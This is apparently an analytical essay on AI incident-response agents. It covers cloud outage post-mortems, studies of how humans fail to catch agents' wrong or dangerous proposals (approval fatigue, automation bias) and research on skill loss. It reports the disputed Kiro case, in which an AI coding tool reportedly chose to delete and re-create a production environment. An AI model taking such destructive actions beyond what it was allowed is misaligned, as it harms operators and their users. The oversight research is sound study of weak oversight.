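Engineers in a novel outage do not know the cause in advance, as the designers of a benchmark do. The reports that cloud operators publish afterwards are the best evidence of what these engineers have to work out. The reports are precise about times and technical causes, but less useful for understanding how the engineers responded, because companies write them for customers and seldom say who knew what or which wrong ideas the team pursued first.

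### An empty address record at AWS

An outage hit AWS's Northern Virginia region, us-east-1, at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, 2025, and lasted about fourteen and a half hours. It started in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on. To reach DynamoDB, a program looks up its name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, which returns the network addresses of machines that handle requests.

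AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB, and software updates them as capacity grows or hardware fails. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two programs that share the work. The Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the load balancers that should receive traffic and the share each should get. Three copies of the Enactor, each in a separate zone of the region, pick up the latest plan and apply it to one DynamoDB address after another.

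The fault was a race condition, an error that appears only when two processes run in a particular order. An Enactor checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the one in force. That night one Enactor was unusually slow, and its check was out of date by the time it reached DynamoDB's main regional address. A second Enactor had meanwhile applied a much newer plan everywhere and begun deleting old ones. The slow Enactor overwrote the new plan with its old one, and the second Enactor then deleted that old plan.

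This removed every network address from the record. It also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. They identified the DNS records as the cause after 50 minutes. By 1:15 a.m. they had repaired some internal tools they needed for the rest of the recovery, and by 2:25 a.m. they had restored all the records.

### A recovery with no procedure

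The fault in DynamoDB was now fixed, but the outage went on for almost twelve more hours. EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, uses a program called DropletWorkflow Manager to track the physical machines they run on. The manager holds a lease on each machine, a temporary claim that it maintains with a check every few minutes. The checks depend on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring for more than two and a half hours. Virtual servers already running stayed up, but AWS could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

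When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew the leases across the whole region. It had so many to renew that attempts timed out before finishing, and each timeout added more work to the queue. The manager was running at full load but making no progress. The overload sustained itself, like the metastable failures that no agent fully diagnosed in SREGym.

AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this situation. Its engineers tried several mitigations, which AWS does not name, while taking care not to cause further damage. At 4:14 a.m., nearly two hours after the DNS repair, they limited incoming work and began restarting selected manager hosts. The restarts emptied the queues, so renewals could finish in time, and by 5:28 a.m. every machine had a lease again.

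Restarting a program and limiting its work are common remedies in operations. But the engineers had no runbook to follow, so they needed knowledge of the system to judge whether they could safely discard the queued work and how many hosts to restart at once. The system manages all of EC2's physical servers in the region.

A later decision was less obvious. New virtual servers were starting again, but the program that delivers their network settings had a large backlog, so some servers went into service before they could communicate properly. AWS's load balancers use health checks to find broken machines and take them out of service. These checks began to fail, pass and fail again on working machines. The extra load slowed the checking system, which triggered an automatic failover and removed still more capacity.

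Monitoring software detected this at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic failover, and the healthy machines came back into service. The engineers had to conclude that the health checks were failing on working machines, and that customers would be better off without this safety mechanism for a few hours. A failed health check usually means a broken machine, so an engineer who trusted the checks might have spent the morning replacing servers.

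AWS's account mentions no incident agent, and the company made its own agent generally available only five months later. Some of the engineers' internal tools were broken for the first hour and a half, which would also have limited an agent that relied on them. After that, the telemetry seems to have been available, and an agent with the right permissions could have carried out all of these remedies. It is impossible to tell whether it would have chosen the right action sooner than the engineers did.

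### A mistaken first hypothesis at Cloudflare

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and protects them from attack. One of its programs uses a file of about 60 traits to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. A database query regenerates this file every five minutes. A change to the database's permissions at 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025 made the query return duplicate rows (Cloudflare, 2025). The file grew past a limit of 200 traits, and the software that routes customers' traffic crashed when it read the file.

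The symptoms suggested the wrong causes. Cloudflare was making the permissions change gradually, so the query produced a good file on some runs and a bad one on others, and the network kept recovering and failing again, which is very unusual for an internal error. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, happened to go down at the same time. Cloudflare had recently seen a series of very large attacks, and some engineers suspected that an attacker was now targeting both the network and the status page. Engineers also spent time early on working on Workers KV, a storage service whose slow responses looked like the source of the trouble.

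Engineers began to investigate at 11:32 and reduced the damage at 13:05 by making two services bypass the current routing software. By 13:37 they were confident that the bot file was the trigger. They stopped distributing new files at 14:24, tested an older one and had it running worldwide by 14:30. Returning to the last good version is a standard remedy, so the two hours before 13:37 went mostly to diagnosis. The failures followed a five-minute cycle, which was a clue only to someone who knew which part of the network ran on that cycle.

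Cloudflare does not report losing its telemetry, although its debugging software used a lot of processing power recording the errors. An agent with access to the log of recent changes could have found the permissions change, made 23 minutes before the first customer errors. It could also have settled on an attack as the cause, as the engineers did, because in benchmarks agents favour the first plausible abnormality they find. Cloudflare's report does not give enough information to tell which was more likely.

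### A recovery that Google had to slow down

On 29 May 2025 Google added a new check to Service Control, which enforces quotas and other policies on requests to its cloud services. Google released the code region by region to catch bugs while they could harm only one region. But the new code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, so the staged release never tested it. Willison (2025) quotes Google's admission that the code had neither proper error handling nor a feature flag. On 12 June a policy change of that kind spread to every region within seconds, according to btw.media.

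In the larger regions, recovery caused a second problem when restarting copies of Service Control all accessed the same database table and overloaded it. Service Control lacked the usual safeguard, randomised exponential backoff, in which each program waits a random time before retrying and waits longer after every failure. Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer whose status page reproduces Google's report, says recovery in the us-central1 region took up to two hours and 40 minutes. To reduce the load, Google's engineers slowed the restarts and sent some traffic to databases that serve several regions.

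To choose these two actions, engineers had to know what Service Control reads when it starts, how much load that table can bear and where else the same data is available. Both actions are standard, and a runbook may well have listed them, but a runbook for restarting a failed service could also have told engineers to restart everything as fast as possible. Whether an agent would have had the access it needed is more doubtful here than at Cloudflare. The network monitoring company ThousandEyes explains that the outage damaged Google's system for deciding what authenticated users and programs may do. An agent whose permissions went through that system might have been unable to act.

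### Microsoft's day without email

The largest cloud outage of 2026 hit Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, along with Teams, Copilot and many other products. It began at 16:20 UTC on 12 November and affected customers for almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. *Microsoft declared a "code red." Here's what that actually means* (Castro, 2026) reports that Microsoft traced the outage to a Windows defect introduced in July and ruled out a cyberattack and AI agents as the cause.

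According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the defect stayed hidden for four months because it made Exchange Online's gateway servers freeze under a heavy load that required three conditions to coincide: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had shifted onto the same gateways, and demand in North America was at its peak. Microsoft says that even this combination was within normal limits and would have been harmless without the defect.

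Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) reports a 14% loss of capacity. Each remaining gateway would have had to carry about 16% more traffic, even before the Teams traffic arrived. As servers froze, the service automatically moved their traffic to others, and eventually more than 80% of the affected gateways stopped responding. When four out of five servers stop, each remaining server faces five times its normal load, so this kind of failure rarely ends by itself.

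Microsoft posted during the outage that its first remedies had "not provided the anticipated relief" (Tsai, 2026, *Microsoft Outage*). The engineers then isolated part of the infrastructure, restarted the affected components there, and let traffic return to see whether they stayed up before repeating the process more widely. This was sensible without a trusted procedure, because a restarted server could easily freeze again under the full load.

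Much of the difficulty was in combining what different people knew. Reuters' *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* (2026) describes responders who exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 Teams chats and struggled to keep a shared picture of their hypotheses and decisions. Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage*, adds that the diagnostic data they needed was spread across several internal systems. A Microsoft vice president compared the conditions to a "fog of war".

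An agent's parallel searches and running summary might help a good deal with this. Microsoft now wants to resolve worldwide incidents within an hour and plans to use more agents to help engineers with diagnosis. It is unclear what part, if any, agents played in November. An agent would need access to all of those separate systems, and the engineers could not have determined from a good summary alone how many gateways they could safely restart.

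### When the agent goes down with the system

An incident agent needs a model to call, somewhere to run, telemetry to read, and credentials to act with. A large outage can remove any of them. In each of these four outages, part of the operators' or customers' own tooling also failed.

At AWS, many users could not sign in to the management website until 1:25 a.m. The service that issues temporary credentials returned errors until 1:19 a.m. and again for about an hour and a half later that morning. AWS's current agent needs such credentials for every approved change, so an agent that got them from the affected region might have diagnosed a fault but been unable to fix it. Most Cloudflare customers could not log in to its control panel for long stretches. Microsoft's customers lost access to Copilot and the dashboards administrators use to manage their devices.

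People lose their tools in the same way. Akamai, which competes with AWS, points out that customers' runbooks for the October outage assumed access to AWS controls that were down. Customers could not open a support case with AWS until 2:40 a.m. But AWS's engineers repaired their own broken tools before moving on to the rest of the recovery. An engineer who knows how a system fits together may find another way in. An agent can try only the routes someone has given it, and it can't try any of them if its model or program is down.

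The model itself can fail. According to his QCon London speaker page, Palcuie's job includes having to "fix Claude without Claude". Anthropic's engineers still have their agent in some incidents, such as the one on New Year's Eve, when requests to one model were failing but Claude could still investigate. The agent becomes unavailable when an outage is broad enough to take down whatever it runs on, and customers have lost the most in those outages.

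Model outages can also coincide with outages at other companies. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine outages that made the news within six days in November 2026. On Friday the 13th, Anthropic reported errors across Claude's website, API and coding tool. That same day, Microsoft was still restoring email, the payroll software company Workday had an outage, and a network failure led the US aviation authority to halt flights nationwide. Hochstein found no explanation for Anthropic's errors, and nothing suggests the outages had a common cause. But a company dealing with its own incident that day might have found a Claude-based agent unreliable.

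A model's overall availability is a poor measure of the risk that an agent will be unavailable during an outage. Suppose a service is down for ten hours a year and its agent's model is available 99.5% of the time. If the two fail independently, the agent will be unavailable for about three minutes of those ten hours. If a single six-hour cloud failure takes down both, the agent will be unavailable for at least six of the ten hours. The model could still be available 99.5% of the time over the year, which allows almost 44 hours of downtime.

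Operators can reduce the dependence by running the agent on another cloud, arranging a second model from a different company, and keeping a copy of the telemetry elsewhere. Google's public status page depended on the environment that had failed, and btw.media reports that the first notice to customers came about an hour late. However, operators must maintain and secure every extra copy. Credentials that still work when the normal permission system is down also bypass the controls that limit what an agent may do, so a company may reasonably decide to give them only to people.

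### How often an outage is new

The usual search for recent changes would have pointed directly at the faulty change in only one of these four outages.

| Outage | When the faulty change went in | What set off the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Google, June 2025 | Two weeks earlier | A policy change |
| AWS, October 2025 | Not disclosed | An unusual delay in one program |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 23 minutes before the first customer errors | The change itself |
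| Microsoft, November 2026 | About four months earlier | Maintenance, redirected Teams traffic and peak demand |

Companies publish detailed reports mainly on their worst failures, so these four can't show how common novel outages are. Data on how many serious incidents repeat earlier ones are scarce. The most useful figure still comes from the study of 152 high-severity incidents, in which documented procedures mitigated over 90%, leaving at most 15 that needed something else. Those remaining incidents were not necessarily novel.

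If the same share held for a team with five serious incidents a year, the team would face one without an adequate procedure about once every two years. With eight engineers taking turns, each would be the primary responder to such an incident about once in 16 years. A serious outage involves more people than the primary responder, but engineers cannot learn to handle these cases mainly from experience.

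AWS's archive of public reports gives a rough idea of how rare the very largest failures are. AWS commits to publishing a report when an issue has broad and significant customer impact, for example by disabling a significant percentage of a service's infrastructure. In July 2026 the latest entry was still the outage of October 2025. But the archive is incomplete, because it had no report on drone strikes in March 2026. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes how the strikes damaged AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain and cut off their power. AWS publishes only after it has closed an issue, which may explain the gap.

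The strikes also show that a new kind of outage can soon become familiar. Drones disrupted AWS's data centres in the region again within weeks, when AWS and its customers had already evacuated to other sites once. Similarly, AWS responded to the October outage by building a test of DropletWorkflow Manager's recovery, so its engineers should be better prepared if that program collapses again.

A repeat outage can be hard to recognise, however. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* covers a September 2015 outage of the same service in the same region as the 2025 outage. Its explanation begins with how DynamoDB spreads tables over many servers, whereas the 2025 outage began in DNS, so a match on service and region alone would be a poor guide to the cause.

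At Google in June 2025, AWS in October and Cloudflare in November, engineers repaired the original fault and then faced an overload as systems and customers tried to reconnect. At Cloudflare, a backlog of login attempts disrupted the control panel for another 50 minutes. An engineer who had read Google's report, or an agent trained on it, could have expected a similar overload at AWS four months later. But neither could have learned from that report which AWS program would be overloaded, or that restarting its hosts would clear the queue.

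## Whether engineers who approve an agent's action really check it

In each of these outages, engineers had to decide which explanation to believe before they changed anything. An engineer asked to approve an agent's action likewise has to decide whether to believe the agent's explanation, and the approval step is of little use unless the engineer examines that explanation. Experiments with nurses, physicians and programmers suggest that people often accept wrong answers from AI, sometimes on problems they could have solved alone.

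### What a sound check involves

An approver has to judge the diagnosis and the proposed action separately. In the SREGym benchmark, Clark and colleagues found that when agents diagnosed a fault correctly, they repaired it in only 68% to 89% of runs, depending on the agent and model. In the other runs, an approver could have confirmed the cause and still accepted a repair that did not work.

Bi, Jiang and colleagues argue in *JustDiag!* (2026) that to judge a diagnosis, engineers need to know what evidence supports it, what contradicts it, which other causes the agent considered and what remains uncertain. Their system breaks each possible cause into smaller, testable claims and records whether the telemetry supports each claim, contradicts it or is insufficient. If no cause is clearly ahead, the system can stop without a firm diagnosis and list the next checks.

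Bi and colleagues tested this on 66 real incidents against a version that kept no such record. Answer scores rose from 51.0 to 57.7, and reasoning scores rose from 44.0 to 50.5. With the record, the system reached a conclusion in 62 incidents instead of 65 and took over two minutes longer on average. The scores rate the system's output, so they don't show whether engineers who read the record would make better decisions.

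An approver also needs to know what else the action will affect and how to reverse it. The agent may leave this out of its report, for example by recommending a drain without noting whether other locations have spare capacity for the traffic.

Even a careful approver can check the wrong thing. In an example from *TSGuard* (2025), an AI workload failed with a message that it could not open a network device. GPT-4o judged a hardware failure most likely and suggested a command for inspecting the device. The on-call engineers found that a user had configured the program to use the wrong device. Inspecting the device for faults would not have revealed that mistake.

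All this takes time, and users may have no service in the meantime. Beth Adele Long of the consultancy Adaptive Capacity Labs says it takes much more effort to evaluate an AI's "wall of text" during an incident than a colleague's brief statement. Responders know from experience how far to trust each colleague. Long also prefers to give agents read-only access during incidents, because an agent able to make useful changes could probably make dangerous ones too. Responders would then have to undo those changes in an already confusing situation (Salter, 2026, *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'*).

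### Nurses with correct and misleading predictions

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes one of the larger experiments on this problem, from Ohio State University, which was published in *npj Digital Medicine* the same year. In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient. A good rating was high for patients who needed emergency care and low for the others.

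All participants saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI prediction of how likely an emergency was, AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, both, or neither. Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

The algorithm had trouble with some cases that participants judged easily on their own. When participants saw its misleading predictions, they got these cases wrong too. Morey and colleagues' analysis suggests that participants could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong. The researchers do not attribute the errors to laziness or to a deliberate decision to leave the work to the AI.

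The annotations helped little. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), performance collapsed even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said it "swept everything else away". Similarly, an engineer at an approval gate may focus mainly on a confident conclusion even when the evidence is shown next to it.

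### How accurate the AI must be

These figures allow a rough estimate of how accurate an AI must be before people do better with it on average. Let *p* be the share of predictions that are correct, *G* the gain from a correct one and *L* the loss from a misleading one. The average change in performance is:

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is zero when *p* = *L*/(*G* + *L*). The lower figures give 96/(53 + 96) and the higher ones give 120/(67 + 120), both about 64%. Combining the smallest gain with the largest loss gives 69%, and the reverse gives 59%.

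The calculation treats every prediction as either one of the best or one of the worst in the study, although most real predictions fall in between. It also weights every case equally. If a misleading prediction did three times as much harm as the study's scores imply, the break-even point would rise to about 84%. The estimate is therefore an illustration, not a safety threshold for incident agents.

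Average accuracy can also hide poor performance on novel incidents, which matter most here. If an agent is right about 80% of familiar incidents and 30% of novel ones, and one incident in ten is novel, its overall accuracy is 75%. That is above the 64% break-even point, but engineers would do better without the agent's advice on novel incidents.

The result also depends on how well people can tell good advice from bad. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, gives a simple formula for a person and an AI working together. If the person follows the AI with probability *R*, the AI is right with probability *A*, and the person alone is right with probability *c*, then:

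Error rate = *R*(1 − *A*) + (1 − *R*)(1 − *c*)

In this model, people follow right and wrong advice equally often, so they benefit only if the AI is more accurate than they are. An engineer who would diagnose 80% of incidents correctly alone, but who follows a 70% accurate agent nine times in ten, would be right only 71% of the time.

Now suppose the engineer accepts 95% of the agent's correct diagnoses but only half of its wrong ones, and is still right 80% of the time after rejecting one. Together they are right 81% of the time, barely better than the engineer alone. If the engineer accepted every correct diagnosis and rejected every wrong one, they would be right 94% of the time. The example leaves out the time an agent saves and assumes that the incidents the agent gets wrong are no harder for the engineer than other incidents. But in this example, most of the possible gain in accuracy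 depends on catching the agent's mistakes.

### Trained physicians with flawed advice

Training in how AI fails does not seem enough to prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six.

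Physicians with unchanged advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the flawed ones lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician. Because every physician had access to ChatGPT, the trial does not show whether they would have done better without it.

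The evidence is mixed on whether experience protects people from following wrong AI advice. Tajima cites a study in which 223 physicians and nurses assessed wounds with AI advice, and those with longer careers were less likely to follow wrong recommendations. But Morey and colleagues write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. A company should therefore not assume that its senior engineers will notice an agent's wrong diagnosis just because they could have diagnosed the incident correctly themselves.

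### From hospitals to on-call work

On-call engineers have some advantages over the participants in these experiments. They can query the system again, ask a colleague or try a reversible fix, and they often see within minutes whether the errors stop. The nurses and physicians judged fixed cases and could not test an explanation by acting on it. Most of the Ohio State participants were students. For these reasons, the effects are probably not the same size for on-call engineers.

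Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, define over-reliance as accepting an AI's wrong output or delegating to it inappropriately, and note that people usually do this unintentionally. People may rely on an AI's answer when a task demands more time or attention than they have, and fluent writing can make the answer seem more reliable than it is. An engineer woken at 3 a.m. by a serious outage has little time or attention to spare, and the agent's explanation will probably be well written.

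Engineers may also read the agent's explanation before they have formed their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls this anchoring, where people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it first. This is hard to avoid when the agent starts as soon as the alert fires. In an AWS trial described in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025), the agent posted its first comment a median of 36 seconds after an incident ticket arrived.

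People can also reject good advice. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that this under-reliance is a failure too, and in an outage it would leave users without service for longer. Engineers should accept most of a good agent's proposals, so a high approval rate alone is not evidence of poor checking. To measure how well engineers check proposals, someone has to know which ones were wrong.

### How people supervise coding agents

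The largest datasets on approval come from users of Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a period when Claude Code by default asked users to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

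Anthropic interprets this as a change in supervision, with new users approving each step and experienced users watching the agent and intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but an interruption does not show that the user caught an error. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who let an agent run also have more opportunities to interrupt it than people who approve every step.

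Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a more direct test. A research firm hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Researchers call this approval fatigue, in which people who see many routine requests stop paying close attention to them.

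An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%.

The testers' low score probably understates how carefully an on-call engineer would review a change to a live service, because the testers were working in a test environment with no system of their own at risk. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with the automatic check, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

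How carefully people check a request seems to depend heavily on what they are asked to approve. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to take individual actions, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they found a mistake, but they evidently consider it. An incident agent that asks for a single approval of its diagnosis and complete repair may therefore get more scrutiny than one that asks for approval of every command.

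Checking more closely may still not uncover a mistake. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily noticed defects that made an automatic test fail, but when the tests passed, they often missed the defect and remained confident in the result. Some made only general checks or never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and others saw the evidence but misinterpreted it.

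When a repair clears an alert but leaves the fault in place, nothing prompts the engineer to look further, as with the defects that passed the tests. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before the experiment, one user admitted to reviewing little of an agent's work unless something failed.

Better displays have had limited success. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) presents three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People reading a log of its steps missed small errors with large effects. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. An operator who judged such a display by engineers' opinions of it could easily overestimate how much it had improved their checking.

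### Engineers with AI diagnoses

Research with on-call engineers is closer to the question but has not measured whether they check an agent's action before approving it. D'Antonio and Xie followed eight engineers at AWS through 232 incident tickets over 17 weeks. An agent searched the runbooks and logs and posted an assessment of each ticket, but the engineers still made the decisions. They praised the agent's speed and wanted to keep using it.

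The study tracked resolution times and runbook changes but did not measure how often engineers accepted a wrong assessment. The engineers also faced little of the pressure of a major outage, since the weekly average time to resolve an automatic alert ranged from under a day to almost 13 days. They had helped to develop the service, so they were better able to check the agent than someone who had only operated it.

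D'Antonio and Xie's system collected data that could fill this gap. After a ticket closed, another agent compared the first assessment with what had resolved the problem, so that it could suggest improvements to the runbooks. A company could use the same comparison to find incidents in which the agent was wrong at first, then check how long its engineers had followed the mistaken explanation.

Some engineers use the evidence an agent gives them. *Log-Insight* (2026) describes a diagnosis tool whose reports list the exact figures behind each hypothesis. In one report, a server address appeared in 15.3% of the error logs and in none of the logs of successful requests. Engineers can confirm such figures in the log database before they act. Engineers who used the tool said this part of the report helped them build intuition about an incident and find further questions, even when they already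 trusted the conclusion.

These engineers may be learning from the incident as well as guarding against a mistake. But this is their own account of what they do, and checking that a figure is accurate is easier than checking what it means. An engineer could confirm the server address, for example, without knowing whether that machine caused the errors or was affected by them.

### The Kiro disruption at AWS

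A disruption at AWS in December 2025 led to a public dispute over whether an AI tool or the people in charge of it were responsible. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, make changes, and that Kiro then chose to "delete and re-create the environment". The disruption lasted 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, and a senior AWS employee called such outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

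Amazon rejected this account and blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the disruption affected only one region of Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. According to The Decoder, the region was in mainland China. Amazon said Kiro requests authorisation by default but the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected". It also denied the newspaper's claim that a second incident had affected AWS.

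The two explanations are compatible. Narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion whether a person or a tool attempted it, but the broad permissions do not explain why the tool chose to delete the environment. The case is also only indirect evidence about approval gates. If Kiro did not ask for approval, nobody had a chance to check the action, and if it did, someone approved a deletion without foreseeing the result.

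Amazon's new safeguards include mandatory peer review for access to production. A colleague who examines a change independently could catch what the engineer missed, but a second approval adds little if both people skim the same explanation. Two reviewers working independently, each with the 13.6% success rate of Anthropic's testers, would together still miss about three-quarters of the dangerous commands. AWS engineers reviewing changes to their own systems should do much better. AWS's incident agent, however, cannot delete resources even with approval, so preventing those deletions does not depend on a reviewer's attention.

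## Whether skills fade or fail to form when AI does the routine work

No published study appears to have compared how well on-call engineers handle failures without AI before and after they adopt an incident agent. D'Antonio and Xie's study at AWS came closest, but the agent was active on every incident, so there were none that engineers handled alone for comparison. The evidence on skill therefore comes from programmers, students, doctors and pilots.

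Ordinary incident records cannot fill this gap. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes *K*₀ for what a person can do without AI at the start and *K*₁ for what the same person can do without it after a period of use. The change in skill is:

Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀

To measure how people's own skills change (Δ*K*), researchers have to take the AI tool away, wait, and then test people on a set of problems that includes unfamiliar ones. Records of AI use show only what people produce with the AI's help. A team's MTTR also reflects work done with that help, so it can improve while the engineers' own skills decline.

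Research on other professions has a similar weakness. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) observes that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions last a single session. The few longer studies follow people's trust in the AI but do not test whether people can still reason without it.

### Programmers learning a new library

The most relevant randomised trial of learning comes from Anthropic's fellowship programme. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, one that kept a timer counting while other functions ran and one that fetched records and handled missing ones. Half could consult a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which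 could see their code and write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz and the group without AI about 65%, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.01). The 65% figure comes from Anthropic's chart and fits the reported gap of 4.15 points out of 27, although Anthropic's summary gives 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, though Anthropic describes them as mostly junior. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience.

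The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors, and narrowest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to people without AI running into more errors and learning by fixing them. Debugging is the skill in the quiz closest to diagnosing an incident. However, Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

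They also watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted the participants by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
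| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may already have been better or more curious programmers.

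The four people with the lowest scores sent between 5 and 15 queries each and took the longest, but they left the assistant to solve the problems. An engineer who keeps asking an agent what is wrong, and then whether the fault is gone, would be working in much the same way.

The main reason for caution is the study's short duration. Participants spent about half an hour on an unfamiliar library and took the quiz straight afterwards, while on-call engineers learn a system over months or years and may pick up in one incident what they missed in another. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because people who use agents spend less time working out what to ask, but they did not test this.

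### Accepting an agent's edits

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested an agent with 54 computer science students, who were asked to build a web page for a variation of tic-tac-toe. One group had an agent that edited their code and showed them each change to accept or reject, much as an approval gate does. The other group had a chatbot that offered only short, generic pieces of code, so those students had to write or adapt most of the program themselves. None of the students knew they would be asked questions afterward.

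The agent group finished sooner, and their pages met more of the requirements. But they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower when both groups answered 12 questions about their own code, a difference conventionally considered large. Students who accepted the agent's edits automatically tended to understand their code less, but they again chose to work that way, so this doesn't show that automatic acceptance caused the difference.

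The students then had to add features, such as a reset button, without the agent. The agent group did slightly better, apparently because they started from better code. After Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first version, the agent group did worse.

This experiment tested knowledge of one particular program, so it comes closer to measuring system knowledge than a quiz about a library does. Students with stronger backgrounds wrote better pages when using the chatbot, but among students using the agent, the weaker ones produced pages that were just as good and understood them less. This suggests that a manager who looked only at resolved incidents might not notice which engineers understood the system less.

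The comparison is limited because the students were working on a small program that was new to them, while on-call engineers may already know their service well when they start using an agent. The chatbot group also had some help from AI, so the experiment does not show how much either group would have understood without it.

### Starting with AI, then working alone

An engineer who joins a team today may have an agent from the first shift, so it matters whether early help slows later learning. Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, studied requirements inspection, which means checking a written description of planned software for vague or contradictory wording. They had 34 students in Florence inspect the requirements for one video game and, a week later, those for another. Half used ChatGPT only in the first session, and half only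 in the second.

The researchers scored each student by combining precision *P*, the share of reported problems that were real, with recall *R*, the share of real problems that the student found:

*F*₁ = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

Scores were about 8% lower with ChatGPT, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. In the second session, participants who had started without ChatGPT improved by about 12%, and those who had started with it improved by about 7% (6% in the paper's summary).

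However, the two groups never took the same test unaided. In the second session, the students who had started without ChatGPT used it, and the others did not. Broccia and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the effect of practice from the effect of the tool, but 34 people is a small sample for that. The students were also beginners looking for nine kinds of problem from a list, whereas engineers facing a novel outage have no such list.

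*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, reports that people who had asked for AI help later gave 3.42 correct answers a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. Weaker solvers may have asked more often, so the help may not have caused the difference.

### When AI helps people learn

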